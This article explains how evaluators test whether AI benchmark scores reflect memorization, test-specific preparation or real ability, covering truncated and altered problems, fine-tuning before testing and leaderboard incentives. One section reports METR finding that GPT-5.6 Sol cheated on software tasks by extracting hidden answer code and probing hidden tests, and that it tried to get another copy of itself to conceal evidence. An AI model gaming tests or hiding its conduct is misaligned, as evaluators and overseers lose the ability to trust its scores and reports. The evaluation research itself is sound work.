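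Cheating and cramming may affect pupils' later results differently. In North Carolina, pupils who crammed stayed slightly ahead of similar pupils who had not. In Atlanta, Sass and colleagues found that pupils whose answers someone had altered went on to do worse in reading than otherwise expected, by a quarter to a half of a normal year's progress in middle school. Results for mathematics were mixed. In the unnamed district, Apperson and colleagues traced part of the harm to pupils missing out on extra help because their false scores suggested they didn't need it. To tell cheating from cramming this way, an analyst would need a reliable earlier measure of each pupil's ability. If the school had been cheating for years, earlier scores might be false as well.

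## Does a model's high score survive problems it has not seen?

An AI model is easier to retest than a class of pupils because it does not forget material between tests, and an evaluator can give the same questions to dozens of other models for comparison. But it is hard to find questions that are certain to be new to the model, since outsiders can rarely check whether its training data contained them.

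Evaluators have three main ways to check whether a model's high score comes from memorized problems. They can use problems written after the model's training ended, which it cannot have memorized. They can alter old problems, for instance by changing the numbers so that a remembered answer is usually wrong. Or they can cut a problem short and ask the model to continue the text. Even an excellent mathematician could not deduce the exact wording of the missing part, so a model that reproduces it has probably seen it before.

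Truncation can show that a model has seen a problem before, but it doesn't measure the model's skill. New and altered problems do, although a poor score alone isn't enough to tell why the model did badly.

Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, test models on uncontaminated mathematics competitions. They point out that AIME 2024, one year's papers from an American high-school contest, is so widely available online that evaluators struggle to separate reasoning from memory. A new contest avoids that problem, but it may be harder or easier than the old one, so a change in one model's score means little by itself. The useful quantity is

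extra fall = fall of the suspected model − fall of comparable models

If a model drops from 90% to 75% while similar models drop from 90% to 80%, only five of the 15 points it lost need a special explanation. The comparison models should start from similar scores, because the same increase in difficulty can lower some scores much more than others. On the S-shaped curve from earlier, with its slope set to 1, making problems one unit harder lowers a score of 98% by about 3 points and a score of 73% by about 23.

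### Finishing a problem from its opening words

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, used truncated problems to investigate a strange result from other researchers. Reinforcement learning normally rewards a model for correct answers, but Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models improved on standard mathematics benchmarks even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. Meta's Llama 3.1 gained little or nothing. Qwen2.5 may have been so good at mathematics that almost any extra training helped, or it may have seen the benchmark problems before and needed only a little training to recall the answers.

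Wu and colleagues gave the models the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each problem and counted how often the continuation matched the missing text exactly. One MATH-500 problem asks how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given the first 40% of the text, which stops before 2²⁴ appears, Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and then gave the right answer, 7. Llama completed the same opening as a different question, about divisors.

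The table gives the share of problems that each model completed exactly from the first 60%.

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

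Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only 60% of each question, while Llama answered 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, whose problems were newly released, Qwen answered 2% and Llama 1%.

This is strong evidence of contamination because Llama's results show that the missing text was hard to guess, and the newer benchmarks show that Qwen was not generally good at guessing missing text. A benchmark's age does not reliably show whether a particular model has memorized it. Minerva Math is older than Qwen2.5, yet the models could hardly complete any of it.

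The length of the opening also affects the result. Given the first 80% of each problem, Llama completed 17.8% of MATH-500 exactly, and 10% of AIME 2025, a contest that had not taken place when Llama 3.1 came out. The last fifth of a problem is often short and conventional. Many AIME problems, for example, end by asking for m + n. Reporting only the 80% figures, without a comparison model, could therefore make an uncontaminated model look contaminated.

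### Random rewards and clean arithmetic

To find out whether contamination also explained the gains from random rewards, Wu and colleagues needed problems that Qwen2.5 could not have seen. They wrote a program that combines whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes into calculations of 1 to 20 steps, and generated 1,000 problems of each length. Qwen2.5's accuracy fell as the calculations got longer, which is expected of a model that has to work out the answers.

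The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 5-step and 10-step problems, using 700 of each for training and 300 for checking. The answers often have many decimal places, so they gave partial credit for near misses. For example, 199.5 earns about 0.75 when the right answer is 200. The model improved steadily with correct rewards. With random rewards, its results were unstable and any gains were marginal. Its performance collapsed with inverted rewards.

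The likely mechanism is a side effect of the training algorithm, which limits how far each update can move the probability of a word, for example to 20% either way. Random rewards push a probability up as often as down, so the pushes cancel out within the limits. Beyond them, the algorithm keeps only the pushes that bring the probability back.

A word with a probability of 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. It can fall below the lower limit and get pushed back up, but it can't reach the upper limit and get pushed down, because no probability can exceed 1. Its probability therefore rises on average. A word at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and can cross either. Memorized answers consist largely of high-probability words, so even random rewards strengthen them.

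Wu and colleagues concluded that the gains from random rewards came from contamination rather than mathematical strength. The experiment supports this conclusion, but the clean problems differ from MATH-500 in more than their novelty. They are long calculations that require careful arithmetic, while MATH-500 includes algebra and geometry, so a training method might help with one and fail on the other because the skills differ. The truncation results are harder to explain without contamination.

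Qwen2.5-Math may still be good at mathematics. When both models were trained on the clean problems with correct rewards, Qwen surpassed the best of its 16 original attempts and Llama did not. Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that Qwen was stronger at mathematics. Like Escalante's pupils, a model can have both mathematical ability and some of the answers. Qwen's MATH-500 score is still unreliable, because we can't tell from the completion rates how many of the memorized problems it would have solved anyway.

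A model that fails to complete truncated problems may still have been trained on the test. If its developer used paraphrased versions of the problems, the model might have memorized the solutions without being able to reproduce the original wording.

### New numbers in old problems

Testing models on altered problems can reveal that kind of memory. In *Benchmarking LLMs’ Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, Hong, Wu and colleagues wrote 230 small programs, each of which generates versions of one problem with different numbers and calculates the answers. Half of the problems came from MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 was drawn. The other half came from LeetCode programming exercises, which the researchers rewrote as mathematics questions because they believed models were unlikely to have seen them in that form. They tested 33 models on the original problems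 and five altered versions of each.

Every model did worse on the altered versions. The table shows four of them, with the average for all 33 calculated from the published scores. (The Qwen and Llama models are versions trained to follow instructions.)

| Model | MATH, original | MATH, altered | LeetCode, original | LeetCode, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 80.0 | 72.2 |
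| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.8 | 81.0 | 66.1 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 87.8 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 37.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.4 | 46.4 | 33.0 | 27.1 |
| Average fall, 33 models | | 9.9 | | 9.8 |

The average fall was practically the same on the LeetCode problems as on MATH, so the fall on MATH may not show how much of the score came from memory. Either the models had memorized the LeetCode examples after all, perhaps from published solutions, or something other than memory lowers scores when the numbers change.

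One of the MATH problems suggests what that could be. It describes a right-angled triangle with short sides of 10 and 24, so the longest side is 26 and the answer is 5/13. In an altered version, the short sides are 16 and 10, and the longest side is √356. Hong and colleagues adjusted the difficulty of the altered problems by hand and found no significant increase in calculation errors. Even so, writers of competition problems choose numbers that work out neatly, and random numbers seldom do. A model that relies on neat numbers has a weakness, but it is more like a pupil who memorized Pythagorean triples than one who had seen the answer.

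Comparison models help to separate these causes. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-72B had identical scores on the original MATH problems, but on the altered versions the first fell by 15.1 points and the second by 6.8. The extra fall of 8.3 points fits the truncation study's evidence of memorization, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B also fell by 9.2 points more than the larger model on the LeetCode problems. It seems to have been fragile whenever the numbers changed, so the altered problems alone would not have shown that it had memorized MATH. With only 115 original problems in each half, a few points of either difference could also be luck.

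Hong and colleagues also counted problems where a model solved the original but failed at least four of the five altered versions. This looks like the signature of a remembered answer. It applied to 12% of MATH problems for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 6% for Qwen2.5-72B, but to 17% for Llama 3.1 8B, which could hardly complete any truncated problems. Luck explains much of this. If a model has a 30% chance of solving any version of a problem, the probability that it gets the original right and at most one of the other five is

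0.3 × (0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴) = 0.16

A weak model with no memory of the problems will therefore produce this pattern often.

Evaluators can also change a problem's text without changing its mathematics. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 such changes to problems from AIME 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while open-weights models lost far more. The paper concluded that the open models' reasoning was too closely fitted to standard formatting. In one case, though, the drop came from a large number of refusals, which total scores don't distinguish from failed reasoning.

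*Brittlebench* (2026) likewise treats sensitivity to the form of a question as a separate trait, which an average score does not reveal. A model's score could fall sharply on reworded problems even if the model had not memorized any of the originals. Such a drop should worry anyone who wants to use the model for real work, but it does not justify accusing the model of contamination.

### When the model cheats during the test

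Using new problems does not stop a model from exploiting the test itself. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its software tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests would check.

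A model can do this even on a new task. An evaluator has to read the *run logs* to detect it. These record the model's commands, its submissions and sometimes its written reasoning. They are the closest equivalent AI evaluators have to Atlanta's erasure counts, and are more informative because they can show what the model did and in what order. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes runs on long tasks that appeared successful but in which the agent had cheated.

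An evaluator who finds cheating must still decide how to score it. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 80% if they count as successes, and 60% (three out of five) if they are discarded. Counting them as failures assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, and discarding them assumes that those tasks were no harder than the rest. The evaluator can't check either assumption from the logs, because the model never attempted those tasks honestly.

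METR faced this choice when it estimated Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond METR's reliable range |

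The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours would put it far ahead of every other model. METR thought 270 hours was unlikely because Sol's scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend suggested that it was not significantly better than the best models of its time. An evaluator who counted the cheating as success would have made Sol an outlier on this metric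 alone.

Under the causal definition given earlier, this is gaming by the model, even if the developer never intended it. METR added that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate depends partly on the test.

OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning under a confidentiality agreement, and its legal and communications staff had to approve the published post. METR said that this review had not changed its conclusions, but acknowledged that OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion that relied on private information. METR also warned that if future models' logs show much less misbehaviour, the models may have learned to hide it. OpenAI had already told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

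### VibeThinker-3B

VibeThinker-3B, the small model from the opening, shows how much an analyst can learn from these tests when most of the evidence comes from the developer. Sina Weibo, a Chinese social media company, released the 3-billion-parameter model on 15 June 2026. Its 94.3 in mathematics came from AIME 2026, and its 70.2 in science came from GPQA-Diamond.

Critics of AI benchmarks call models with one outstanding score *benchmaxxed*, meaning tuned to do well on benchmarks with little regard for whether they get better at anything else. The charge can cover leaked test problems, heavy practice on similar problems, or selective reporting, and each requires different evidence.

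Xu and colleagues published enough scores to show that the model is not a one-metric outlier among models of similar size.

| Test | VibeThinker-3B | Best of ten other models with 3 to 14 billion parameters | DeepSeek V3.2 (671 billion) | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 94.3 | 85.0 | 94.2 | 91.7 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 76.4 | 63.4 | 78.3 | 83.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 80.2 | 72.0 | 80.8 | 87.4 |
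| IFBench (following instructions) | 74.5 | 59.2 | 60.7 | 70.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 70.2 | 81.9 | 82.4 | 91.9 |

VibeThinker-3B outscored three of the four other models with 3 or 4 billion parameters in science, so its science score is low only compared with much larger models. It also leads the small models in mathematics, programming and following instructions, and a leak from one benchmark could not explain a lead in all three.

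VibeThinker-3B's comparison with large models on AIME is less impressive than it looks, because the contest has only 30 problems a year and each is worth 3.3 points. Most of the leading models are within about one problem of one another. On the 400 harder problems of IMO-AnswerBench, VibeThinker-3B trails Gemini 3 Pro by almost seven points, which is still remarkably close for its size.

### Does reasoning compress better than knowledge?

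Xu and colleagues explain the uneven profile with their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. Solving competition problems takes a limited set of procedures, such as searching for an approach, checking conditions and correcting errors. A model can reuse these on every problem, so they fit into few parameters. Facts are harder to compress because one fact about chemistry seldom implies another, so a model needs many parameters to store them.

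One of their own results partly supports this. They tried a procedure that generates 32 attempts at each problem, has the model check five important claims in each attempt, and chooses the answer with the most reliable support. Each attempt's weight is the share of its claims that pass, raised to the fifth power, so an attempt with four passing claims gets a weight of 0.8⁵, or 0.33. The procedure raised the AIME 2026 score from 94.3 to 97.1, removing about half of the errors. In science it raised the score from 70.2 to 72.9, removing only 9% of the errors. More thinking should help little if the model lacks the facts. But the procedure also removed only 18% of the errors on IMO-AnswerBench, where missing facts are a less obvious problem, so the pattern is not consistent.

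A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that the developers concentrated on mathematics and programming, and training aimed at some tasks tends to make a model better at those tasks than at others. Qwen3.5-4B, with only a billion more parameters, scored 76.2 in science and 84.0 on AIME 2026, which suggests that training matters as well as size. Researchers could test the hypothesis by training models of several sizes with the same recipe. If the hypothesis is right, science scores should rise with size much faster than mathematics scores. They could also give the model the relevant facts with each science question and see whether the gap closes.

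### Could the model have seen the problems?

VibeThinker-3B started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which belongs to the same series as the models that had memorized much of MATH-500. Wu and colleagues reported similar signs of memorization for Qwen2.5 on LiveCodeBench, so the programming score in the table should be read with some caution. The Qwen2.5 models date from 2024, so they could not have memorized the AIME 2026 problems.

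The later training is harder to assess. Xu and colleagues removed training examples that shared sequences of words with the test sets. This catches copies but can miss rephrased test problems. It is weaker protection here than it would be for ordinary web text, because their method made new training problems by rewriting existing ones. The AIME 2026 problems were public by early April at the latest, more than two months before the model came out, and the technical report gives no date for the end of training.

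The model scored 91.4 on AIME 2025 and 94.3 on AIME 2026. A model that had memorized the older contest but not the newer one would normally do worse on the newer one. Gemini 3 Pro's score did fall, from 96.0 to 91.7, but that is little more than one problem and too small a difference to support an accusation against Google. Both contests were public before the model's release, so the comparison cannot rule out that it had seen both.

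The best evidence for the model comes from programming. Xu and colleagues ran it on 32 problems from eight LeetCode contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026, with four separate attempts at each problem. Of its 128 first submissions, 123 (96.1%) passed LeetCode's hidden tests. The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well* miscounted these as 128 problems. It also said they came from after the end of training, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

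The number of problems matters because attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. Four of VibeThinker-3B's five failures came in one contest, where seven other models also had exactly four. A single hard problem probably accounts for all of these failures. Failing one more such problem would have lowered VibeThinker-3B's score to 93.0%, below GPT-5.2 and another model that it beat. The result is good evidence that the model can solve new problems of this type, but its exact rank is uncertain.

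Comparing it with large models on an older benchmark and on the new contests is more revealing.

| Model | LiveCodeBench v6 | LeetCode contests |
|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 80.2 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 83.6 | 89.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85.0 | 90.6 |
| GLM-5 | 85.5 | 76.6 |

VibeThinker-3B scored below all three large models on LiveCodeBench but above them on the new contests. If its LiveCodeBench score had depended on leaked problems, it should have fallen further behind on the contests. The result is therefore evidence against memorization, although the two tests may suit different models for other reasons. The contests were also too easy to separate the very best models, since GPT-5.3-Codex got all 128 submissions right.

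Training on the test answers, the strongest form of benchmaxxing, is therefore an unlikely explanation for the programming results. The developers did train the model heavily on similar problems, and they describe this training in detail. They reported no results from an equally recent contest in mathematics, the field where the model became known.

### What remains untested

In *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, a review on his website, Raschka stresses that the scores come from the developer. Xu and colleagues ran their own model but took the other models' benchmark scores from company reports, public leaderboards and official records, so the models did not share a harness. A different harness can change a score by many points, as the two used for GPT-6 Astra showed. Xu and colleagues also graded mathematics answers with both a checking program and a language model acting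 as judge. This could hardly affect scores on AIME, where every answer is a whole number, but on IMO-AnswerBench a judge might accept an answer that another developer's program would have rejected.

Raschka also notes that the developers did not test the stages of their training separately, so nobody can tell which stages produced the gains. He would keep the 97.1 separate from the ordinary AIME score because reaching 97.1 took 32 attempts per problem. He also reports that, according to the developers, the model was not trained to use tools or to program as an agent. Its contest results, even if they are honest, therefore give someone little reason to choose it for help with a large software project.

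No one appears to have published an independent rerun of these benchmarks, although informal tests are easy to miss. There also seem to be no results for the model on truncated problems or on AIME 2026 with the numbers changed. Anyone with modest hardware could run these tests, because the model is small and available to download.

The downloadable version has not changed since June 2026, so every contest held after that is new to it, whatever its developers used for training. An evaluator could run it on the next few mathematics competitions alongside Qwen3.5-4B and DeepSeek V3.2, using the same harness and grading method for all three. If its lead over Qwen3.5-4B persisted, leaked problems could not be the reason. If its score fell back towards 84 while the other two models' scores held steady, the 94.3 would be much harder to defend.

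## What happens when every model gets the same preparation?

New contests could show whether VibeThinker-3B had memorized old problems, but not how much of its lead over Qwen3.5-4B came from heavy practice on similar problems, because that practice helps with new problems too. To find out, an evaluator can give the rival models the same practice and see whether the lead remains.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, but the organizers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. Training on the test task is also hard to detect or forbid, so the researchers suggest giving every model plenty of it:

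1. Test every model as its developer released it.
2. Collect training examples of the same kind of task, leaving out the test questions.
3. Fine-tune a copy of every model on those examples.
4. Test the copies, and compare the new scores with the old ones.

### Newer models lose their lead

The researchers tested 56 models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of multi-step math word problems. The models ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and none had been tuned for chat. The researchers divided them into those from before November 2023 and those from after, because around then developers began to report practices such as adding instructions to pretraining data.

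Newer models often train on more text, so a fair comparison has to allow for computing power:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

(A *token* is a word or part of a word.) By this formula, Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, took about as much computing as Llama 2 70B, trained on 2 trillion. The researchers then fitted

accuracy = guessing level + slope × (log compute above a threshold) + lead of newer models

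At equal compute, the newer models led the older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models and retested them, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both leads shrank to about half a point, too little to distinguish from zero. The older models gained far more from the training, and some that had scored at guessing level improved by more than ten points.

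The researchers tested whether preparation could produce leads this large by using only older models and fine-tuning copies of the larger ones. The copies beat the originals by slightly more than the newer models had beaten the older ones. The lead disappeared again after both groups received further training.

| Comparison | Gap before equal preparation | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
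| Newer and older models, GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without extra training, MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without extra training, GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older models, ARC Challenge as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| Newer and older models, HellaSwag as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The last two rows come from an experiment with question format. ARC Challenge consists of school-level questions (it is unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles), and HellaSwag tests common sense. Evaluators normally score both by calculating which answer is the most probable continuation of the question under the model, without showing the model the list of options. In that format, newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, newer models led by more than 11 points on the same questions. On MMLU, hiding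 the options cut the newer models' lead from 7 points to less than one point.

A model that had memorized the answers should benefit in both formats. The newer models' advantage on MMLU therefore probably came from being better at multiple-choice questions, with little of it due to memorized answers or wider knowledge.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches mathematics as well as the test's format. The older models caught up with the newer ones after a modest amount of training, but the newer models' skill could still have been real.

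Attributing the original lead to preparation also assumes that the models got enough extra training that more would hardly help any of them, and that fine-tuning at the end resembles what developers do during pretraining. The older models were able to catch up, which is some evidence for the first assumption.

### Sixty-one models and 24 benchmarks

If unequal preparation distorts each benchmark differently, removing it should bring the benchmarks' rankings of models into agreement. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this with 61 models from six families. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, 1,464 copies in all. They trained each copy on the benchmark's own training examples, going through them five times at each of three learning rates, which control how far each example moves the parameters.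 They then used a separate set of questions to choose which version to test.

They measured agreement with *Kendall's tau*, which considers every pair of models and checks whether two benchmarks put them in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Tau is 1 if two rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With 61 models there are 1,830 pairs. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.52 means two benchmarks rank about 439 of those pairs in opposite orders, and a tau of 0.76 means they do so for about 220.

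On average, giving every model the same preparation removed about half of the contradictions between benchmarks. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs.

| | Models as released | After equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Average tau, all pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Natural Questions Open and the other benchmarks | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Language-understanding benchmarks with one another | 0.54 | 0.75 |
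| The two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Variance explained by the first principal component | 70% | 86% |
| The same, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

Natural Questions Open, where models answer factual questions in their own words, was the oddest benchmark at first. Qwen1.5-14B came about 50th of 61 on it, just behind a version of GPT-2 with 335 million parameters. After equal preparation, Qwen1.5-14B came about 14th and the GPT-2 model about 57th. (These positions are approximate, because the researchers rearranged models whose scores were statistically indistinguishable.)

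Most of the disagreement between Natural Questions Open and the other benchmarks disappeared after the training, so that part came from how prepared the models were for this kind of question. An analyst who saw only the original scores, with a tau of 0.23, would have had strong apparent support for the defence that the metrics measure different things. The analyst might have concluded that Natural Questions Open measured an unusual ability, and that Pythia-12B, in about 23rd place, had far more of it than Qwen1.5-14B. Having to write out the answers can't fully explain the disagreement, because GSM8K, the only other benchmark of the 24 that requires it, had a tau of just 0.06 with Natural Questions Open before the training.

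The rise in the first principal component's share of the variation fits the same account. If one combination of scores explains 86% of it, less is left for separate strengths such as reasoning or factual knowledge to explain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some apparent specialities in earlier studies came from models' exposure to particular tasks.

Fine-tuning might have created the agreement by making the models more alike. To check, the researchers measured how well each model predicted text written in 2025, after the release of every model in the study. For models without instruction training, the ranking on this measure before any fine-tuning correlated with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78. The agreement must therefore reflect something the models had before fine-tuning.

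The first component may largely reflect size and computing power. The models ranged 200-fold in size, from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the first component rises with the computing power used in pretraining. The Qwen figure of 93% does not rule this out, since those models also ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Two models of the same size could still have real specialities that a single component does not capture.

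The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Twenty-two of the 24 involve choosing between given answers, and none tests long agentic tasks. Zhang and colleagues dropped five others because more than a fifth of the models, mostly small ones, did not improve with training. Dropping them was reasonable, but it removed cases where the method might have worked badly. They also dropped a benchmark whose original ranking of the models ran opposite to nearly all the others, which made the models' original results look more consistent than they were.

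### What the result says about one model

Suppose model X scores 82% on a benchmark and model Y scores 70%, though the two are similar in size and do about equally well on other benchmarks. An evaluator then gives both the same preparation.

| | X | Y | Remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 82% | 70% | 12 points |
| After preparation, first possibility | 84% | 83% | 1 point |
| After preparation, second possibility | 86% | 75% | 11 points |

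If the lead falls to one point, about 11 of the 12 points came from preparation that X had and Y lacked. Qwen 1.5 lost its lead this way in the study of 56 models. Before fine-tuning, it was clearly ahead of Llama 2 and Pythia on both benchmarks, and every Pythia model did no better than guessing. After the same fine-tuning, none of the three families did better than the others at equal compute.

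Such a result does not prove that X's developer was gaming, since the preparation may have taught X something useful. But a rival could gain nearly all of the 12 points with some fine-tuning, so those points are poor evidence that X's underlying model is better.

If an 11-point gap remains, X probably has an ability that this training does not quickly give Y. But a leak could produce the same result. If X has memorized answers to the test questions, Y cannot learn them from the training examples, which do not include those questions, so X may keep its advantage.

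Even if X's lead disappears after equal preparation, X may still have seen leaked questions. It may have memorized 60 questions that Y can solve after some practice. Both models then get those questions right, so the contamination doesn't show in their total scores. Equal preparation corrects only for differences in practice, so the evaluator also needs to use fresh items or truncated problems to check for leaks.

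The method can also make a real lead disappear. If training lifts both models to 98%, their scores are too close to the maximum to show any difference between them. Unsuitable training settings can also damage a model. In the 2025 study, fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2 and four other models until the researchers reduced the learning rate. As a further check, they gave only the newer models the best of five learning rates on MMLU, and the gap between newer and older models remained about half a point.

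Zhang, in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, compares ordinary testing to an exam for which some students happen to have studied the right material. He says that giving models the same training before the test measures their potential, meaning how well they adapt to that training. This is useful to someone who plans to fine-tune a model, but the ordinary score is more useful to someone who will use the model without further training, because it was obtained under conditions like their own.

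Outsiders cannot run the test on many commercial models because it requires access to the model's weights or a service that fine-tunes the model for them. Zhang and colleagues reply that the fault lies with providers who don't allow fine-tuning. The complaint is fair, but evaluators still have no result for the models that attract the most attention. Computing time is another obstacle, since the 2025 study used about 10,000 hours of processor time for fine-tuning and 400 for testing.

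### Equal preparation without a training set

Many newer benchmarks come without training examples, and evaluators who collect their own can get very different results. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned the same small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the source.

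Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. The model first practises that question by reinforcement learning, which teaches it the expected format. It then practises the benchmark's own questions without the official answers. The model writes 32 answers to each question, and the program treats the most common one as correct. If the most common answer is 7, given in 14 of the 32 attempts, those 14 attempts earn a reward even if the true answer is 8.

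Changing the question used in the first stage changed the results by less than one point, though this is an easier test of stability than changing the whole training set. Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half, to check whether practising on the test questions themselves inflated the scores. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

Like fine-tuning, the method made results more consistent across benchmarks. The correlation between models' scores on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. On one small model, the method took 6.6 times as long as ordinary testing, compared with 32 times for fine-tuning on a large training set.

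Wang and Heckel then examined specialist versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other researchers had trained to reason. In published results, these versions led the original model by an average of 27 points. After both stages of practice, the average lead almost vanished, and the original beat several of the specialists. A version of Llama showed how extreme the effect can be:

| MATH-500 | Published score | After equal preparation |
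|---|---|---|
| Llama model before reasoning training | 0.6% | 40.5% |
| The same model after reasoning training | 50.0% | 46.3% |
| Lead | 49.4 points | 5.8 points |

Practice without an answer key raised the model's score from 0.6% to 40.5%, so the untrained model can't have been as bad at mathematics as its first score suggests. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are really gains in familiarity with the task.

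They may be right, but the size of the change is uncertain. The published scores came from other researchers' set-ups, so part of each original gap could be due to differences in testing. Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized much of MATH-500, and that even random rewards could bring out those answers. Practice by majority vote might do the same, in which case the original model caught up partly by recalling answers. Splitting the benchmark in half would not reveal this, because the model could have memorized both halves.

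One group of specialists, the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, stayed ahead after equal preparation. These models had learned from the written solutions of a much stronger model. Wang and Heckel take this result as a sign that learning from a strong teacher can improve reasoning itself.

The second stage works only if the most common answer is a reasonable guide to the right one. On a benchmark of medical diagnoses, a model that skipped the first stage learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time, because it was rewarded for matching the most common answer, whether or not it was correct. Majority voting also doesn't suit programming, where two correct programs may look completely different. Majority voting should suit contests such as AIME, whose answers are whole numbers, so an evaluator could use it to compare VibeThinker-3B with Qwen3.5-4B.

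### Would developers stop preparing for the test?

Developers who know that every model will get the same preparation may see less reason to pay for their own. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, studied this with game theory. In their model, each developer has a model of fixed quality and decides how much to spend on preparing it for one benchmark. Its payoff is

reward for its place on the leaderboard − cost of preparation

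The central concept is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no developer can do better by changing only its own. In a contest between two developers, suppose A has the better model, first place is worth 50 and second place is worth nothing. If neither prepares, B gains by spending 10 to overtake A. A then spends enough to retake the lead, and B responds. Eventually overtaking would cost B more than 50, so B gives up and spends nothing. A then no longer needs to prepare and stops, which lets B overtake for 10 again, so no pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium.

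Now suppose the organizers train both models on the task before testing them. Further practice brings smaller gains, and overtaking A would cost B 60. B doesn't try, A has no need to respond, and the leaderboard shows the better model first.

Chen and colleagues proved that the general case works the same way. An equilibrium exists only if, for every two neighbours on the leaderboard, overtaking costs at least as much as the higher place is worth. In that equilibrium, nobody prepares and the ranking follows quality. They state more broadly in the paper's summary that current benchmarks have no equilibrium, but they prove this only where some place is worth more than it costs to gain. That condition is most plausible when scores are close.

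The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Preparation costs rise at least in proportion to the amount.
- A better model scores higher than a worse one with the same preparation.
- Preparation brings diminishing returns, and each model's score approaches a limit.
- The extra preparation a weaker model needs to match a stronger one does not shrink as the target score rises.
- Developers know the quality of one another's models, and scores contain no noise.

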